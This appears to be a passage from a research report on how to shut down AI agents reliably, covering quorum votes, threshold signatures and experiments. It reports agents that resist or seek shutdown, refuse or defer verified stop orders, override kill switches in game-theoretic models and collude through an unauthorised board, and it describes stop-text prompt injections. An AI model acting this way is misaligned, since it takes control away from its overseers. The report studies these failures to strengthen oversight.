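A platform can also be wrong or compromised, so the company needs to test it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and has stopped acting. The company could try to send a one-cent payment with the stopped agent's credentials to see whether the bank refuses it.

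The article recommends that organisations test agents as a team. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. A drill that stopped one agent would not have shown whether the others could carry on its work.

### Agents with a reason to seek shutdown

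An agent may have an incentive to cause its own shutdown even if nobody has hijacked it. Suppose the reviewing agent has checked 40 invoices correctly and has one left, which it has an even chance of getting right. If the company scores it on the share of invoices it gets right, stopping now gives it 100%. Continuing gives it 98.78% on average, because a mistake would leave it with 40 out of 41. If the company counts correctly checked invoices instead, stopping gives it 40 and continuing gives it 40.5 on average.

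Now suppose the agent can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The chances in the second column are invented for illustration.

| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Expected share correct | Expected number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to prevent shutdown | 1% | 98.79% | 40.495 |
| Leaves the button alone | 10% | 98.90% | 40.450 |
| Tries to cause shutdown | 90% | 99.88% | 40.050 |

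An agent that maximises the share will try to cause the shutdown, and one that maximises the number will try to prevent it.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a general version of this result. If an agent prefers what happens when the button is pressed, it will reliably try to cause the pressing, and if it prefers what happens otherwise, it will try to prevent it. The proof applies to agents that can affect the button, and assumes at first that tampering changes only the chance of shutdown. It also needs six conditions:

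1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
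6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Making the agent indifferent to shutdown, the obvious remedy, takes great precision. If the company counts an abandoned invoice as a mistake, an agent that stops early scores 97.56%. The agent then has a reason to prevent shutdown rather than seek it.

Thornley's second theorem explains why indifference is so fragile. It keeps the first and fifth conditions above and assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. His example is an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can be indifferent about at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference,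 which may give it a reason to tamper.

Tampering usually takes time or resources, but this may not deter a patient agent. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts next period than 50 now. If it sees no value in an extra period in which it discovers nothing, it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 later. Thornley's third theorem generalises this to both preventing and causing shutdown. A more patient agent will give up more to do either.

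Training an agent to dislike tampering breaks the third condition, but Thornley doubts that this is enough. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only that method and still mislead people about whether to press it. Its aversion might also be too weak when the stakes are higher than in training. He is exploring agents with incomplete preferences instead.

The theorems don't show that today's language-model agents want to be shut down. A model whose choices vary with the wording of a question may not meet the first or fifth condition, and then the theorems don't apply to it. A separate verifier also keeps the payment agent away from the shutdown button, but an agent that wanted to stop could still deliberately trip a detector or send its supervisor an alarming report.

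*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI this preference on purpose, by making its own shutdown its only final goal. Its designers would keep the shutdown button out of reach until the AI had done enough useful work. They might lock the button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down. This would act as a tripwire. The AI would also have less reason to gather power than one with an open-ended goal, since shutdown ends all its activity.

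The proposal assumes that training produces exactly this goal and that the designers set the barriers correctly. If they don't, the AI may misbehave so that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson accept this risk and suggest a slow shutdown that cuts the AI's computing power until it can do nothing to speed up the process, so that doing its work becomes the quicker way to reach shutdown. They also warn that an AI might come to value pressing the button more than shutting down. It could then disable the button and keep pressing it, in effect falsely reporting that it had stopped.

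Sub-agents are a further risk. An AI that has to finish a task before it may shut down could create helpers that don't share its goal, and they might keep running after it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson think the AI would have reason to make them safe, since badly designed helpers could frustrate its plans. A company would still need the platform's records to find and stop them.

An agent built this way couldn't have the free right to stop that suits the payment agent, because it would stop before paying any invoices. If ordinary agents have an easy way to stop, one with a reason to seek shutdown doesn't need to cause trouble to get it.

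## The case for a vote among peer agents

Peer agents may notice trouble that nobody else sees. Suppose the payment agent has five peers. One reviews invoices, and the others keep the supplier register, match bank statements, forecast cash and prepare tax returns. At two in the morning an attacker hijacks the supervisor and uses it to make the payment agent pay false invoices. The supervisor won't stop the payments, the head of accounts is asleep, and a detector may not react because the payments look ordinary. But the agent that matches bank statements can see that the payments have no matching purchase orders, and the agent that keeps the supplier register can see that the account numbers are new.

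That is a good reason to let peers start a shutdown, but no single peer should be able to complete one. A peer didn't create the payment agent or lend it any authority, so it has none to take back. Every peer with kill authority also gives an attacker another target. If he has an independent 1% chance of hijacking each peer, he has a 5% chance of hijacking at least one of five and a 32% chance of hijacking at least one of 39. He could then use one hijacked peer to stop all the others before they reacted.

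A quorum, the number of separate approvals needed before a command takes effect, forces him to hijack several.

### How many approvals to require

Let n be the number of voters, f the number the attacker controls and k the number of approvals needed. The attacker can produce f approvals by himself, so he can't forge a kill if

k ≥ f + 1

He can also withhold those approvals when the payment agent really should stop. Only n − f honest voters remain, and they can stop it without him if

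k ≤ n − f

Some value of k meets both conditions only if f + 1 is no larger than n − f, which means

n ≥ 2f + 1

If two of five voters are hijacked, k must be exactly 3. The two hijacked voters are then one approval short of forging a kill, and the three honest voters are just enough to approve a genuine one. The table shows what happens with other values of k.

| Approvals required from five voters | Hijacked voters needed to force a stop | Hijacked voters needed to block one |
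|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A majority vote is the right choice only if a false stop and a missed stop are about equally bad. Suspending the payment agent by mistake does little harm, so two approvals may be enough. Stopping the reviewing agent by mistake is more dangerous, so a company that lets peers stop it at all should require four.

The target shouldn't vote on its own shutdown, because an attacker who has hijacked it would already control that vote. If the company has only five agents and any of them may be the target, that leaves four voters for each shutdown, and four voters can tolerate only one hijacked agent among them.

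The verifier should also count different keys rather than approvals, so that one voter can't approve three times. It should accept only voters the operator has listed, or a hijacked supervisor could create three new agents and have them vote.

### One signature from several key shares

The simplest way to hold the vote is to collect k ordinary signatures on the same command and have the verifier check each one. A threshold signature replaces these with a single signature that the voters can produce only if at least k of them cooperate.

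*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) specifies such a scheme. Like the RFC for Ed25519, it is informational and not an internet standard.

FROST splits the group's private key into shares by hiding it in a polynomial. Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five voters should be able to sign. Whoever sets up the keys picks a random polynomial of degree two that equals 7 at x = 0, such as

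p(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

Voter 1 receives p(1) = 10, and voters 2 to 5 receive 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a polynomial of degree two, so any three voters hold enough to work out p(0). For voters 1, 2 and 3 the sum is 3·10 − 3·15 + 1·22 = 7. For voters 2, 3 and 4 it is 6·15 − 8·22 + 3·31 = 7. Two voters learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a polynomial that fits their two shares. (The real scheme uses whole numbers that wrap around at a prime of about 2²⁵².)

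If the voters sent their shares to one computer to combine them, that computer would learn the key and could sign alone from then on. FROST avoids this because the second half of an Ed25519 signature is a simple sum, S = r + c·s. (The letter c replaces the earlier k, which now counts approvals.) Since the secret number s is a weighted sum of the shares, each voter can compute its own part of S separately:

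1. Each signer picks two secret random numbers, d and e, and sends the matching points on the curve to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the command and the full list of points.
3. Signer i returns zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c. Here sᵢ is its share and λᵢ is its weight, such as the 3, −3 and 1 above. The number ρᵢ depends on the command and on everyone's points, which guards against a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.
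4. The coordinator adds the results. The shares add up to s·c and the random parts to r, so the total is an ordinary S.

The verifier checks the result with the same equation as before, using one public key for the whole group. A single signer using ordinary Ed25519 can safely compute r from the message, but in FROST a predictable r would let an attacker recover a key, so every signer needs fresh random numbers.

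The scheme stays secure even if an attacker controls the coordinator and k − 1 signers. It is weaker against blocking, because any of the three signers the coordinator picks can ruin the attempt by staying silent or sending a malformed share. The coordinator can tell who sent a bad share and try again without that voter, but it needs a time limit to detect silence. If two of five voters are hijacked, they can spoil two attempts before the three honest voters succeed. A hijacked coordinator can block every attempt, though Connolly and colleagues describe a version without a coordinator.

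They also recommend that signers check what they sign. A voter that signs whatever the coordinator sends adds no protection, no matter how good the cryptography is.

For five voters, separate signatures are better. They show which three agents approved the stop, whereas a threshold signature looks the same whoever took part. The key shares in a threshold scheme also fix the number of approvals required, so a company that wants two approvals for one agent and four for another needs two sets of keys. FROST is more useful when the receiving system accepts only one signature, as some kill endpoints do.

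### Counting approvals and agreeing on one command

Approvals count together only if they cover the same command. Suppose three honest peers conclude that the payment agent should stop. One signs an order to suspend run 4417, another signs an order to terminate it, and the third signs an order to suspend it but uses a different nonce. The verifier has three commands with one approval each, so the payment agent keeps running. One peer should therefore propose an exact text for the others to sign or reject.

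Voting gets harder when several verifiers count the votes. Suppose the company pays through three gateways, each with its own verifier. Two honest voters send their approval of a stop to all three gateways, but a hijacked voter sends its approval only to the first. That gateway counts three approvals and blocks the payment agent, which keeps paying through the other two gateways.

In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this kind of disagreement in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors who may tell different people different things. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

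With three generals and no signatures, one traitor is enough to make guaranteed agreement impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander did give two orders, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

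Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger groups. Without signatures, m traitors require at least 3m + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven.

Signatures remove this bound. If the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can show each other the two signed orders. Both then know that the commander is a traitor and apply the same rule, fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever orders conflict. With m traitors, everyone who receives a new order adds a signature and passes it on. Once an order carries m + 1 signatures, at least one of the signers is loyal and has already sent it to everyone else. This works for any number of traitors, but the number of messages rises quickly. It can reach 24 with five generals and two traitors, and 15,120 with ten generals and four traitors.

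The result also assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that clocks roughly agree. If an attacker can delay messages for an unknown time, a gateway can't tell a silent traitor from an honest participant whose messages are late, so it has to decide after hearing from n − f participants. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. To guarantee that one of the shared members is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must again be at least 3f + 1, even with signatures.

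A company can avoid most of this trouble if peers may vote only to stop an agent. A gateway that holds three valid approvals can forward them to the other gateways, which check the signatures and stop the agent too. The earlier conditions on n and k are enough because no order can conflict with this one. If peers could also vote to resume, orders could conflict, which is a good reason to leave that decision to a person.

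### When language models have to agree

The generals in the 1982 paper follow an algorithm exactly, but language models may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on a seemingly easy task. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds of messages to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

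Without any traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Warning the agents that traitors might be present, when there were none, lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to eight honest agents. The traitors rarely got the group to agree on a bad value, but they often prevented it from agreeing at all. In a shutdown vote, a group that can't agree would fail to stop an agent that should be stopped.

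These were small models from one family, and the traitors used a single strategy, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current models. The task was also harder in one respect than a vote on a fixed command, because the agents had to agree on one of many numbers. The experiment is still a good argument against letting peers discuss a shutdown until they agree. Ordinary software should instead ask them to vote on one command, collect their signed answers and close the vote after a few seconds.

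### Honest voters who are wrong together

Even a perfectly run vote can reach the wrong result. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solution guarantees only that every processor uses the same input, which may be meaningless if it comes from a faulty sensor. If the payment agent's peers all read the same forged report about leaked supplier data, they may all vote to stop the agent.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), a preprint linked to its authors' own infrastructure project, calls this an epistemic fault. Its example is a request to give a read-only service account permission to write to a live system. Several AI validators receive the same request and evidence. They all authenticate properly, answer in time and sign the right message, but the quorum approves a change that breaks a security boundary. No validator was hijacked in the sense the counting conditions cover.

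He and Yu therefore add two quantities. One, e, limits how many honest voters may endorse the same wrong action. The other, u, limits how many honest votes may be missing when the action is right, because the voters are offline, undecided or mistaken. Both are limits that hold with a chosen probability, not with certainty. Putting them into the counting argument from above gives

f + e + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f − u

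and so n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1. Five voters with k = 3 could cope with two hijacked voters when every honest voter was right and reachable. If the company allows for one deceived voter and one missing voter, the same five can cope with only one hijacked voter. Coping with two would take seven voters and four approvals.

However, e may grow with n. The table assumes that each voter has a 10% chance of approving an unjustified stop. In the middle column, voters err independently. In the last column, half of each voter's errors come from false reports that fool every voter at once.

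| Approvals required | Chance of a false stop, independent errors | Chance of a false stop, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 of 21 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Adding voters makes a false stop very unlikely if their errors are independent. If they share errors, the chance of a false stop never falls below 5%, and going from five voters to 21 barely reduces it.

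These are also the chances for a single vote, and an attacker who can call votes repeatedly gets a new chance each time. Even at 0.9% per vote, a hundred unjustified proposals would produce at least one false stop about 58% of the time. The verifier should therefore limit how often each peer can propose a shutdown, though the limit could also delay a peer that has found a second real problem.

The number of hijacked voters may also change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a fixed and known number of traitors, while a malicious instruction can spread from one agent to the next. It concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language-model agents. That conclusion is too strong for a simple count of signatures, because the conditions on k depend only on how many votes the attacker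 controls when the vote takes place. But the company can't know that number. If an infection spreads from two voters to three, a quorum of three of five fails, even though every signature is still valid. Voters can slow such an infection by examining the evidence separately and not reading one another's explanations before they vote.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents on the unauthorised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a majority vote among all the agents on the board, the attackers alone could have blocked a shutdown.

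### Agents that would defer alone but not together

Voters can also fail together because of their incentives. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, AAMAS, 2026) studies when agents leave a decision to a human. It defines an agent as corrigible if the agent does at least as well by waiting for human approval as by acting on its own or switching itself off.

In the version with one agent, an action has a value u that the human knows and the agent doesn't. The human is only partly rational and approves the action with probability

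e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1 and a value of 0.48, the human approves about 62% of the time. The agent believes that u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent waits for the human when it is uncertain, because the human knows more than it does. If it is confident, it expects to lose more from the human's mistakes than it would gain from the human's knowledge, so it does not wait. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

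In their two-agent example, a company has two advertising campaigns, one for each agent. Each agent can launch its campaign and override the marketing manager's kill switch, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap the campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Running both splits the budget, so the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Alone, each agent would wait, since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. The table shows what each agent expects when both are active, with agent 1's figure first. It omits scrapping, which is never the best choice.

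| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39, but it can get 0.41 by launching. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects only 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither agent can then do better by waiting instead. Each overrides the manager because she might run only the other campaign.

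In general, an agent considers what its own action adds, given what the other agent does. When agent 2 launches, launching campaign 1 as well changes the total by 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16. The expected gain is more than twice that limit, so agent 1 no longer waits.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the joint value is the sum of the separate values. The other agent's choice then changes the value of both options by the same amount, so agents that would each wait alone also wait together. This holds for any number of agents. It can fail when the values are combined in other ways, and even adding a constant to the sum may be enough to break it. The paper reports that this failure is the norm across many such combinations, but gives detailed results for only one.

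The model doesn't include voting. It also assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate, and can override the kill switch. With a separate verifier, the payment agent's peers can't override it. The model's conclusion that testing each agent alone doesn't establish how a group will behave still applies. A peer may also have a stake in the result of a vote. If the company scores the cash-forecasting agent on how well it predicts payments, that agent has a reason to vote against a sudden suspension, which would spoil its forecasts. Voters should not gain or lose from whether the target keeps running.

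### Voters from separate models and branches

Defenders of peer voting can answer the problem of shared errors by proposing voters that differ from one another. The voters can run on models from several developers, come from different branches of the company's hierarchy, and receive different evidence. A supervisor in one branch then can't instruct a majority, and a trick that works on one model may fail on another.

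There is discouraging evidence that models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 paper, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlations between pairs of models were between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures probably overstate how much the models share mistakes. If three good forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, although none of them reasoned badly. Some answers may also have been in the training data.

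*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem with surprising events by measuring how often two models pick the same wrong answer. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. That pair was an extreme case, but models generally showed substantial agreement when both were wrong, and more accurate models agreed more. A company that picks the best model from each developer may therefore get less variety than it hopes for. In a yes-or-no vote, two voters that are both wrong always vote the same way, because there is only one wrong answer.

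Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson showed that independently developed versions of a program can still fail together. The paper proposes choosing voters by how strongly their errors correlate in tests, as well as by their number. He and Yu say that using different models, prompts and tools might reduce shared failures, but they want measurements to show that it does.

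For the payment agent, the company could write several hundred false reports and count how often three or more of the five voters approve a stop. Even if this never happens in 300 tests, the true rate could be about 1%. An attacker will also look for the report that works best, so the rate on ordinary tests tends to understate the danger.

A simpler precaution is to treat all voters that run on the same model as one block. If a stop needs three approvals from five voters, no more than two voters should run on any one model, for example two each on two models and one on a third. A false report that misleads every voter on one model then yields at most two approvals. If a developer withdraws a model, at least three voters remain and can still stop the agent. The same limit makes sense for branches, since a hijacked supervisor may control every voter below it. Even so, two misled voters on one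 model and one hijacked voter on another are enough for a false stop.

Varied voters may also be less able to judge the evidence. The agent that prepares tax returns is less likely to share the reviewing agent's mistakes, partly because it knows less about invoices. If it can't judge the evidence, it will either abstain, which makes missed stops more likely, or accept the proposal's claims without checking them. Each voter needs access to a relevant record of its own, such as the bank statement, the supplier register or the purchase orders.

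In the invoice system, a peer vote is a reasonable backup for the hours when the supervisor may be hijacked and no person is available. Three of five peers could suspend the payment agent, but not terminate or resume it. They should have no power over the reviewing agent and should alert a person instead, because a single convincing report could otherwise lead the whole group to suspend the only agent that checks the payments.

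## Does a signature change what language-model agents do?

An order to stop an agent can come from a detector, a supervisor or a vote, but if it reaches the agent only as text, whether the agent obeys depends on its language model. Biyani and colleagues tested whether models handle such orders better when they can have a signature checked. Without that check, models that resisted false orders planted in files tended to ignore genuine requests too. Verification could help models reject false orders and obey genuine ones, but the experiment measured its effect only on how often they ignored genuine ones.

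### How the ShutdownMod experiment worked

Biyani and colleagues cut off recordings of coding agents partway through, inserted a stop request and observed how a model responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' conversations with coding agents). Seven models each received six different requests at ten points in every recording, for a planned total of 63,000 trials. The requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a notice that a team had cancelled the task.

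Each trial followed the same protocol:

1. A controller, a program outside the model, creates a new Ed25519 key pair.
2. It signs the text of the request together with the task's identifier and the time of issue, then discards the private key.
3. The agent's instructions, which it receives before the request, identify the trusted operator by a fingerprint, a short code computed from the public key.
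4. The stop request arrives with a reminder that it is a "signed operator directive" and that the agent can verify it.
5. The agent replies TERMINATE to stop, DEFER to postpone the stop, REJECT to refuse it, or VALIDATE to ask for a signature check.
6. After a VALIDATE, the controller checks the signature and whether the request belongs to this task. It returns the verdict, and the agent then chooses one of the other three replies.

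The agent can reply TERMINATE without requesting a signature check, and a successful check doesn't stop the agent by itself. The model never handles the key or runs the check, so it can't produce a valid verdict by writing "verified" in its reply.

The protocol is simpler than a real operator's would be. Each key signs one request and each agent receives one request, so the experiment doesn't cover stolen keys, replayed commands or a sender who has a valid key but no authority over the agent.

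### Fewer missed stops, with one exception

Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as non-compliant if the agent deferred, refused or issued another task command. With the protocol, this happened in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. They also ran the two benchmarks without the protocol, with 300 planned trials per model on each. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, where most of the differences were larger.

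| Model | Non-compliance without the protocol | Non-compliance with the protocol | No valid stop with the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 26.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last column, calculated from the published stop rates, corrects for a difference in scoring. In the runs without the protocol, any reply other than a valid TERMINATE counted as non-compliance. In the runs with it, a reply that contained neither a valid choice nor a task command was put in a separate category and did not count as non-compliance. Fable 5 gave such replies in 6.1% of its trials, so when both sets of runs are scored the same way, its non-compliance fell from 23.0% to 6.1% rather than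 to zero.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the conclusion depends on the scoring. The rise from 6.7% to 8.5% is small enough to be due to chance. But when trials with and without the protocol are counted the same way, the share of trials without a valid stop rises from 6.7% to 28.5%, so the protocol seems to have made the model considerably harder to stop.

Formatting errors may explain some of this. On Terminal-Bench, a valid stop needs the right word in one field, an empty list of commands and a matching true-or-false value in a third field, and a model trying to stop can get one of these wrong. Biyani and colleagues also excluded the 2.36% of saved Terminal-Bench responses that lacked the third field, which removed more of Kimi K3's responses than of any other model's. An operator who relies on the model's reply would have the same problem, because an agent that formats its stop incorrectly keeps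 running.

On SWE-bench, the protocol helped every model except Grok 4.6, which stopped every time with or without it. Kimi K3's failures fell from 11.0% to 3.7% on an equal count, and DeepSeek's fell from 16.0% to 12.4%.

### Was it the signature?

Besides the signature, the protocol included a statement that a trusted operator existed, instructions for responding to a shutdown request, and a label identifying the request as an operator's directive. Any of these additions could have made models more likely to stop.

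GPT-5.6-Sol's results suggest that the signature sometimes had little effect. On Terminal-Bench, the model obtained a verdict in 6.9% of trials but stopped in 99.7%, so in at least 92.8% of trials it stopped without checking the signature. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in at least 66%. These models may have responded to the words "signed operator directive", which a forger can also write.

The results for each wording point in the same direction. For "Stop now, please", which names no sender, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 23.7% to 1.7%. For an emergency halt from a "human overseer", it fell only from 3.1% to 2.2%, because nearly every model had already obeyed it. The protocol helped most where the original text gave the model little reason to think that anyone in charge had written it. (These figures use the published scoring, so they somewhat overstate the gains.)

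To isolate the signature's effect, an experiment would have to keep the instructions and the reminder but remove the option to check. Testing requests with forged signatures would be more important. Biyani and colleagues mention "baseline forged requests" in their discussion, but they report no trial in their results or appendices in which a signature check failed. On the two benchmarks, every check that the controller accepted returned VERIFIED. The trials with orders planted in files were run without the protocol, so they don't show whether it protects against false stops either.

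An optional check protects an agent only when the agent uses it. Ash, the agent that an impostor tricked by changing a display name, compared user IDs in one chat channel but not in another. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. The model could still fail to compare it with the sender's ID.

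The experiment also differed from live use because the software blocked the agents' task commands and nothing was at stake. The models may have realised this. Two other models judged the transcripts and rated those from the benchmarks as almost certainly tests, with average scores of 0.948 and 0.975 out of 1. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.430 before the shutdown exchange and 0.788 with it, so the stop request made the sessions look more like a test. The scores don't measure what the tested models believed, but they are a reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts for working agents.

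### Refusals after a successful check

Some agents confirmed that the order was genuine and still didn't stop. The published figures imply that this happened after about 0.3% of successful checks on SWE-bench, 0.9% on Terminal-Bench and 1.1% on SWE-chat. The highest rate was Qwen's on SWE-chat, at 5.4%.

These rates are much lower than those for agents that didn't check. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of trials after a successful check and in 28.7% of the others. The check may not have caused the whole difference, because the model chose when to request one. A model that already treats an order as fake may be less likely to check it. Making the check automatic in a randomly chosen half of the trials would show how much of the difference it causes.

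Another model, Jev 1.13, sorted all the agents' non-compliant replies by the explanation given, whether or not the agent had checked. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6% of these replies. Most of those came from Qwen, which rarely used the available check in such cases. On SWE-chat, the most common explanation (25.8%) was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason and kept working in 52.1% of replies. These labels describe what the agents wrote, which may not be why they continued.

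Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry, and wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix". In another trial it verified a scheduled shutdown but deferred it because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. A human employee might reasonably ask for a minute to save a file, but an agent that delays a shutdown without permission has overruled the operator.

Some replies also reflected misunderstandings. In 18.5% of the classified SWE-chat cases, the agent accepted the order in its explanation and asked for no delay, but still replied DEFER. A few agents justified their replies by saying the signature was invalid. On the benchmarks, no accepted check had returned that result, so these agents had either misread the result or never obtained one.

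Proof of identity can also cause the opposite problem. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how displayed identities influence agents, tested attestation, which keeps the identity labels and proves they are genuine. With MiniMax-M3, attestation increased the study's "terminal harm" measure in every harness tested because it made the labels more credible. Hiding the identities helped most consistently. A valid signature from a hijacked supervisor could similarly make a model trust a false reason for stopping, though the study isn't about kill commands.

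### Forged orders in task data

Biyani and colleagues hid the planted orders in files and query results, so stopping was the wrong response. These orders all used the "human overseer" wording. The table compares these trials with about 50 others per model, in which they added the same sentence directly to the terminal's output as a genuine request. Neither set of trials used the protocol.

| Model | Stopped for a planted order | Failed to stop for the same wording sent directly |
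|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 of 32 | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 32 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12 of 32 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 5 of 32 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 32 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 1 of 32 | 4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 of 32 | 18% |

The two models that best resisted planted orders were also the only ones that ignored some genuine orders with the same wording.

But the trade-off between missed and false stops is milder here than on average across all six requests. Kimi K3 failed to comply with 29.1% of direct requests overall, but it complied with every one that used this wording and resisted 27 of the 32 planted copies. It must have told them apart by something other than the wording, probably where the text appeared. An order at the end of the terminal's output looks more like a message to the agent than one inside a program file, which looks like part of the file.

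An order's position is a useful clue but weak evidence, because an attacker who controls a program the agent runs can also print text at the end of its output. The agents in the invoice system receive text from the bank's website, the supplier register and the email system, and anyone who takes over one of these can choose where a false order appears.

### Stop signals on web pages

Some researchers have tried to use this weakness. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can stop an agent that is doing something harmful. The owner of a website can't shut down a stranger's agent, but can control what the agent reads there.

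The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of task, such as collecting personal data or looking for security holes. Lee and colleagues placed stop text on the second page that the agent visited, so an agent that hadn't refused the task by then always saw it. They tested four kinds of text:

- a direct command to stop
- a legal notice that cites computer-misuse laws
- a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to trigger refusals
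- AutoGuard, a hidden text that another model wrote and improved by trial and error, meant to persuade the agent that its task is illegitimate

Success meant that the agent stopped as soon as it saw the text, before doing any harm. Among agents that had not already refused on their own, AutoGuard succeeded in 47.1% of cases on average, the direct command in 46.3%, the legal notice in 22.6% and the optimised string in 3.7%. Results varied widely between agents. AutoGuard stopped 98.1% of the agents that used Grok-4.3 and could view pages as images, while Gemma4 agents stopped only 8.9% of the time across all four texts.

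An attacker who expects stop text can give the agent standing instructions to ignore it. With such instructions in place, the direct command worked in only 7.7% of cases and AutoGuard in 16.4%. Removing a model's safety training had less effect. Agents without it ignored the legal notice almost completely, but AutoGuard still stopped 39.5% of them.

Lee and colleagues then tested the same texts on agents with legitimate tasks, using only GPT-5.2, so the table's rates for malicious agents are also for that model. Those rates count agents that had already refused as failures of the text.

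| Text on the page | Malicious agents stopped | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The direct command stopped about half of the malicious agents and prevented almost all legitimate work. AutoGuard was more selective, but legitimate agents still failed more than 70% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. Some of these failures may have come from confusion rather than deliberate stops, because the optimised string disrupted many legitimate tasks but rarely stopped malicious agents.

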